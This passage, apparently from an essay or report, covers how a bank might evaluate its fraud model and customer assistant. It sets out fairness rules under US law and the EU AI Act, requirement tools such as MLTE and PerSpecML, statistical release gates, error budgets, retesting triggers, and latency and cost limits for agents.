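US courts have decided disparate-impact cases for decades without a single formula for fairness. In a hiring case, the plaintiff shows a difference in outcomes, and the employer must then show that its practice is job-related and necessary. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well, so the difference in outcomes does not decide the case alone. This approach is more sensible than writing one metric into law for every use, but courts apply it after people have been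 harmed, and it gives a team little to test against before release. A team can prepare by recording which measure it chose, why, and which alternative models it compared.

### Disclosure for general-purpose models

The model behind the bank's assistant falls under a separate part of the AI Act. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their testing and its results, and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires these providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money,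 information and computing power, which addresses the neglected question of who pays. But the code covers severe, large-scale risks, which are unlikely to include wrong answers in Polish about card fees.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* argues that lawmakers should instead require suppliers and deployers to gather information about fairness. A supplier that did not study fairness itself would at least have to disclose enough for outside researchers to do so, and deployers would have to test their own systems and disclose facts about their users. Researchers do not yet understand well how choices in training affect fairness in use, and a rule that selection rates must stay within 80% of each other would make no sense for a model that might write poems or sort job applications. The paper also rejects the common belief that curating the training data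 can ensure fairness, which is a problem for any attempt to extend the approach of the AI Act's Article 10 to such models.

Outside researchers matter because, as Reuel and colleagues found, suppliers report little themselves. The paper on disclosure cites a few cases in which published audits led companies to change or suspend a system. It also acknowledges that transparency guarantees nothing without a means of redress, and that disclosure can expose sensitive information or burden small firms.

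Local Law 144 is a warning for this proposal too, because it is largely a disclosure law and few employers disclosed. General-purpose models would be easier to police in one respect, because there are few main suppliers of language models and a regulator could see which of them had published nothing. New York has to watch a very large number of employers, each of which can say that its tool is exempt.

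## What an adequate evaluation would include

Neither of the bank's systems is high-risk under the AI Act, so the bank has to decide for itself what to test. A good evaluation would start before anyone trains or buys a model and continue for as long as customers use it. Researchers have built tools for several of the steps, but most of the people who have tried them are their makers.

### Agreeing on the requirements

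The data scientists and the payments team should set the requirements together, with someone from operations and someone from compliance, because each group knows something the others need. The data scientists, for example, can say which limits would reduce accuracy the most.

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is an open-source program and procedure built around such meetings. Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues (2023), in *MLTEing Models*, proposed five steps:

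1. The model's developers and its future users agree on accuracy goals.
2. The developers improve the model until it beats an agreed baseline.
3. Both sides negotiate the other requirements, such as fairness and running costs.
4. The developers test the model against those requirements.
5. The software compiles the results into a report.

If the bank followed this order, its data scientists might not hear about the five-gigabyte limit until they had chosen a model that needs 8.5. Under the current MLTE documentation, teams can negotiate continuously instead. The form they fill in, the *Negotiation Card*, has fields for the processors, memory and storage available in production. The bank should complete those fields at the first meeting.

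People at such a meeting can easily forget a quality that none of them works on. PerSpecML, a diagram with a matching form, can remind them. It lists 59 concerns under five headings (system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data) and suggests who should discuss each one, as described in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023). *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project against online fraud that used it. One data scientist there said the user-experience part had shown that response time mattered as much as accuracy, which narrowed the choice of model from the start.

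Somebody then works out the model's share of each limit, as the bank did by subtracting 90 milliseconds from 150, and writes it down. *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer) includes a template that can help, with fields for the goal, the acceptance criteria, the part of the system concerned, the priority and the owner. Its example is a requirement for good training data, and the acceptance criteria make that requirement checkable. The data must contain no duplicates, the two classes may differ in size by at most 15%, and someone must check at least a tenth of the data by hand and find 95% of the labels correct.

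The bank would have to extend this template. It defines the owner as the person who implements the requirement, and it has no field for whoever decides what happens when a version fails. Its suggested types of requirement include latency but not fairness. Fairness also needs more discussion than the other types, and Boufaied and colleagues recommend agreeing with stakeholders on a definition and a measure that suit the product.

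### From a requirement to a test

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes how MLTE's developers use the six-part scenario to turn a requirement into a test. The stimulus and its source determine the test data, the response measure becomes the pass criterion, and the environment becomes the conditions the tester has to reproduce.

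Their example is a botanical garden that lends visitors small devices for identifying flowers. The model must be right at least 90% of the time in every section of the garden, which is a fairness test with the sections as the groups. It may use at most 512 megabytes of memory and, "to ensure reasonable response time", 30% of the processor.

Two of the conditions would be poor examples for the bank to follow. One relies on processor use, which is a weak substitute for response time because a device can be slow while its processor is idle, for instance when it is reading from storage. Timing the answer is just as easy. The other requires the model to recognise blurred photographs as often as sharp ones, and checks this with a significance test. If a model passes whenever the test finds no significant difference, a tester can help it pass by using very few photographs. It would be better to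 state the largest acceptable drop, say three percentage points, and require enough photographs to rule out a bigger one.

The data scientists should test the model alone first, because those tests take little effort and a failure at that stage saves everyone else's time. The payments team then runs a load test on the whole approval, in which a program sends artificial requests at the expected rate. The program must send them on schedule without waiting for earlier answers, because waiting would prevent a queue from building up.

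The test also has to run long enough that a few unusually slow payments barely change the p99. Ten minutes at 200 payments a second gives 120,000 payments, of which 1,200 are slower than the p99. The team can then raise the load until the system exceeds its limit, which shows how much capacity is spare. Running the system for a day would reveal any gradual rise in memory use. Sending payments at the times recorded on a busy Saturday would reproduce the bunching that random intervals miss.

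### Eight requirements for the bank

With invented figures, the bank's list might look like this:

| System | Requirement | Test | Who runs it | If a version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | A score within 60 ms for 99% of payments, at 200 a second | Load test of the model on a production server | Data scientists | Head of payments holds the release or adds copies |
| Fraud model | At most 5 GB of memory per copy | Peak memory at the largest batch | Data scientists | Release stops; data scientists shrink the model and repeat every test |
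| Fraud model | Wrongful refusals for recent immigrants at most 1.5 times the rate for others | Refusals by group over three months of honest payments | Data scientists | Head of compliance rejects the version or asks for more data |
| Payment approval | An answer within 150 ms for 99% of payments, at 400 a second | Load test including the history lookup and fixed rules | Payments team | Head of payments adds servers or holds the release |
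| Payment approval | The same 1.5 limit for the model and fixed rules together | Refusals by group for the whole approval | Payments team | Head of compliance changes a rule or the refusal threshold |
| Assistant | First words within 2 s for 95% of questions, and no pause over 2 s | Timed questions every hour, from a customer's connection | Assistant's product team | Product manager delays the launch or complains to the supplier |
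| Assistant | Polish answers correct at most 5 points less often than English ones | The same 1,000 questions in both languages | Product team, with Polish-speaking reviewers | Head of compliance keeps the Polish version switched off |
| Assistant | Complete Polish replies take at most 1.5 times as long as English ones | Timing of the same replies | Assistant's product team | Product manager asks the supplier for a fix or tries another model |

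Naming who is responsible for testing each limit matters as much as setting the limit, because a written limit did not make interviewee P14a feel responsible for testing. The list has no memory limit for the assistant because the supplier runs the machines.

### Release gates when measurements vary

A release gate is a test with a fixed threshold that a new version must pass before it is deployed. Such a gate is difficult to apply because the same version gives a different result each time. For example, suppose the limit is 60 milliseconds, and the data scientists load-test one version five times and measure p99 latencies of 55, 58, 54, 61 and 57 milliseconds. The version would pass four times and fail once.

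The average is 57, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs vary, is 2.7. An upper limit for the true average is:

upper limit = average + t × standard deviation ÷ √runs

For five runs and 95% confidence, t is 2.13. The upper limit is therefore 57 + 2.13 × 2.7 ÷ √5, or 59.6 milliseconds, so the version narrowly passes.

A gate based on a single run would produce many errors. If run results follow a bell curve, a version with a true average of 62 would pass about 23% of the time. If an engineer could rerun the test after each failure, up to five attempts in total, it would pass about 73% of the time. Under the five-run rule, its chance is below 1%. That rule also stops good versions, since one with a true average of 57 would fail about a third of the time. With ten runs, it would fail only about 5% of the time. The bank should therefore choose the number of runs before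 testing starts and count all of them.

A similar calculation works for the fairness limit:

upper limit = ratio × e^(1.645 × √(1 ÷ refusals in group B + 1 ÷ refusals in group A))

The 8-bit version of the fraud model had a ratio of 1.4. If it wrongly refused 700 of 100,000 payments by recent immigrants and 10,000 of 2 million by other customers, the upper limit would be 1.49 and the version would pass. With half as many payments by recent immigrants and 350 wrongly refused, the ratio would still be 1.4, but the upper limit would be 1.53, and the head of compliance should wait for more data. The formula treats payments as independent, so the limit would be higher if a few customers accounted for most of the refusals.

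Requiring a version to pass many tests also blocks some good versions. If a good version has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it passes all eight only 66% of the time. Teams that see good versions fail this often soon learn to ignore the tests. The bank could let a few tests, such as those for memory and wrongful refusals, stop a release automatically, and have the rest send a warning to the manager named in the table.

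### Targets for a model in use

A service-level objective is a target for a running service over a set period. For the fraud check, it might be a score within 60 milliseconds for 99% of payments in any 30 days. The remaining 1% is the error budget. At 4 million payments a day, the bank handles 120 million in 30 days, so the budget allows 1.2 million slow payments. One bad day with 600,000 slow payments would use half of it. Once the budget runs out, the team releases only repairs until the service is back within its target. This gives data scientists who want to release a new version, and operations staff who want to leave a working system alone, an agreed way to decide when to release.

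The bank could stay within its monthly budget for late payments despite a very bad hour. If every payment were slow for an hour at 200 payments a second, 720,000 customers would have waited, and the bank would still have 40% of its budget left. The bank therefore also needs an alarm for short periods, for example one that goes off whenever more than 5% of payments in ten minutes are late.

The bank can see delays at once, but it learns about wrongful refusals only when customers confirm that a refused payment was theirs. If it asks them by message, customers who read the bank's language poorly may be less likely to reply, and the bank would then undercount wrongful refusals of recent immigrants, the group whose treatment it is trying to check. Telephoning a random sample of refused customers, in their own language where possible, would give a better estimate.

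### When to test again

The US Department of Defense (2025), in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that frequent changes of configuration make it hard to generalise from any particular test. One such change was the bank's move to a 4-bit model, which nobody retested for fairness. If the bank had agreed in advance on a list of changes that require retesting, it would not have had to rely on someone noticing that a new test was needed.

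| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, quantisation or pruning | All of them |
| New hardware or batch size | Latency and memory, then a comparison of decisions on stored payments; fairness too if decisions changed |
| New fixed rule in the approval software | Latency and refusals by group for the whole approval |
| New prompt or help pages for the assistant | Answers and reply times in each language |
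| New version from the supplier | All the assistant's tests |
| Many more payments, or a new type of customer | Load tests and refusals by group |

Hardware and batch size belong on the list because they can slightly alter a model's outputs.

Prompt changes are easy to overlook because editing a few sentences doesn't feel like building a new version. In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners and found that the prompt often served as the main requirements document. One practitioner described continually changing old prompts as tests revealed new needs. The researchers suggest that teams keep numbered versions of their prompts and review them with stakeholders.

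The bank can enforce the list for its own model with a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the model's files and settings. The head of compliance approves one fingerprint, and the release software blocks the installation of a model with any other. The bank can't access the supplier's files, so for the assistant it has to repeat a fixed set of questions every night and look for sudden changes.

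Somebody will later need to know what the bank tested and why it accepted the result. Model cards are the usual place to look, but Maffey and colleagues point out that they are meant to document the model, not its evaluation. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes recording the configuration, scores and resulting decision for each round of evaluation. Teams write a card even when they release nothing. At the bank, a card for the rejected 4-bit model would save next year's data scientists from trying it again.

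### Whether the tools work

The studies of MLTE, PerSpecML and the requirement template mostly report what users thought. None compares teams that used the tool with teams that did not.

Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated MLTE when they proposed it. A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported that several model teams in one organisation had adopted it because many of their models were failing during integration or in operation. Users said that it helped them identify more requirements and catch failures earlier, but the paper gives no numbers for teams, users or failures. All 22 practitioners surveyed by Lewis and colleagues agreed that considering a wider range of qualities finds more problems before production, but they were rating the idea, and a user study of the tool had not yet been done. MLTE's developers wrote all three papers.

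Bajraktari and colleagues tried their template in two German IT companies, each of which employed one of the authors. At adesso, five experts looked at a first draft. Two would recommend it, one would not, and two were neutral. The researchers then removed two fields and took it to Serapion, where the managers of three projects each used it to write down one real requirement. The managers and developers found it useful. According to the paper's abstract, the evaluation shows that requirements became more complete, but nobody counted the requirements written with and without the template.

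PerSpecML has been through more rounds of evaluation, all run by its makers. On two courses, 68 people used an early version on an invented bank-loan problem and rated it 3.7 out of 4 for usefulness and 3.1 for ease of use. Six practitioners then reviewed specifications for two finished projects at an oil company. One noticed that the team could have asked at the start how strongly the product should push users to follow the model, a question it had reached only during validation. Later, 14 practitioners at the retailer Americanas, 11 of them novices, specified two new systems. Thirteen strongly agreed that PerSpecML was useful, and ten were willing to use it again. People tend to be polite about a tool when its inventors ask for their opinion, so the reviewer's example is more convincing than the scores.

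The fraud project that Romao and colleagues describe ran for six months in 2025 at EXA, a Brazilian security company. Ten developers and other staff combined PerSpecML with a method for planning the work. Their classifier for scam messages outperformed the company's existing one. But no second team worked without the method for comparison, and the paper's first author ran the PerSpecML workshop and helped the team throughout.

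*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on a related question, what makes engineers build biased models. About 400 AI engineers each developed an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then checked 8.2 million predictions against the real results of 20,000 people. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort when they had it.

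The experiment gives the bank a good reason to spend money on data that represent all its customers. But it is six years old, and it did not test whether a written fairness limit or a release gate changes what a team does. The bank still has to measure refusals by group, because better data make a biased model less likely but do not rule it out.

### Cost, paperwork and gaming

A start-up with three engineers cannot spend a week discussing 59 concerns. At EXA, ten staff needed a two-week sprint to specify three models and check that two of them were feasible. Several found PerSpecML long, and two junior developers thought it hard to learn and apply. A small team could begin with a response-time limit under realistic load, a memory limit, one fairness comparison between groups, and the name of the person who decides what to do when a test fails. It could also copy tests from MLTE's catalogue,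 which has at least one example for each of the 30 qualities listed by Lewis and colleagues.

Staff at Serapion thought that a proof of concept did not need the template. That is sensible if the team already knows any hard limits, such as a five-gigabyte maximum. Fairness testing is the part a small company cannot scale down, because it needs as many payments from group B as a large bank does to detect the same gap.

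Forms can also be filled in and then forgotten. At EXA, staff warned that the specification could become a "dead document", helpful to newcomers but seldom reopened. MLTE reduces this risk by giving each requirement a number that links it to a test. If the bank ran those tests on every new version, a limit without a test would be easy to spot. A manager could still choose a limit so loose that everything passes, so the record should include the reason for each threshold and for any later change to it.

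People who have to meet a limit often find ways around it, sometimes without meaning any harm. Suppose an engineer programs the fraud check to give up after 59 milliseconds and return an average score. The check would meet its time limit, and it might pass the fairness test too, since no payment is refused on an average score, but the bank would catch less fraud at busy times. To prevent this, the bank should count unscored payments as late and set a minimum for fraud caught under the same load. It should also keep some test data away from the people who tune the model, and replace those data periodically.

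### Requirements that nobody can know yet

The most serious objection is that teams cannot write requirements for something they have not yet seen working. The interviews by Cannavale and colleagues support this objection. Their participants built agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as looking up an account and then changing it. These teams typically started from a vague need, built a version, watched what it did and revised their requirements. One team found an agent making confident but unsupported claims, added a requirement against this, and delayed the release.

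This is a good reason to revise requirements, but it applies to some more than others. The bank promised shops an answer within 150 milliseconds before anyone built a model, and experiments won't change that promise. But people learn only with practice how much fraud a model can catch, or how an assistant should answer an angry customer. The requirements for one participant's small, well-defined project were nearly right from the start.

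The tools allow for this. PerSpecML's form uses an "E" to mark the concerns that depend on experiments. Romao and colleagues used a series of "layers of done", each with its own criteria, so that a team could release a modest model and improve it later. The bank could require its fraud model to catch 70% of frauds in the first release and 80% in the next, while keeping the same limits on time, memory and wrongful refusals.

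### Agents whose running time varies

Cannavale and colleagues found that latency and token cost are more prominent requirements for agents than for much traditional software. Their interview study contains no measured running times, but simple arithmetic shows why a single time limit does not work.

Suppose the bank turns its assistant into an agent that can also handle disputed payments. Each step, such as looking up a payment or asking the customer a question, takes about four seconds of computing. A question about fees needs three steps and takes 12 seconds, while a dispute needs 30 steps and takes two minutes. If disputes make up 10% of the tasks, the p95 is two minutes. If they fall to 4%, the p95 drops to 12 seconds, although the agent has not changed. Whether the agent met a limit on the p95 of all tasks would therefore depend mostly on what customers asked.

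The bank should therefore set a limit for each type of task. Even then, tasks with more steps are more likely to include a slow one. If 1% of steps are slow, about 26% of disputes contain at least one slow step (1 − 0.99³⁰), compared with 3% of questions about fees.

An agent's cost rises faster than its running time because the agent typically sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, three steps require the model to read 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 tokens, and 30 steps require 465,000, nearly 80 times as many. Suppliers may charge less for text the model has already processed, but a cap on the number of steps is still worth having.

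For disputes, the bank's requirements might be:

- The customer sees a message about what the agent is doing within 3 seconds, and a new one at least every 15 seconds.
- The agent settles the dispute or passes it to a member of staff within 4 minutes and 40 steps.
- It correctly settles at least 80% of a fixed set of test disputes without help, over five runs of each.
- Customers writing in Polish get a correct settlement at most 5 points less often than those writing in English, and wait at most 1.5 times as long.

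The third requirement prevents an agent from meeting its time limit by giving up early. It specifies five runs because an agent may solve a dispute on one attempt and fail on the next. Interview participants also judged agents over repeated runs, with a test set and some deliberately difficult cases.

Whenever the agent makes a new kind of mistake with a real customer, the product team should add that case to the set of test disputes and decide whether it calls for a new requirement. The other limits can stay fixed for longer, since the bank can ask customers how long they are willing to wait for a dispute to be settled before it builds the agent.
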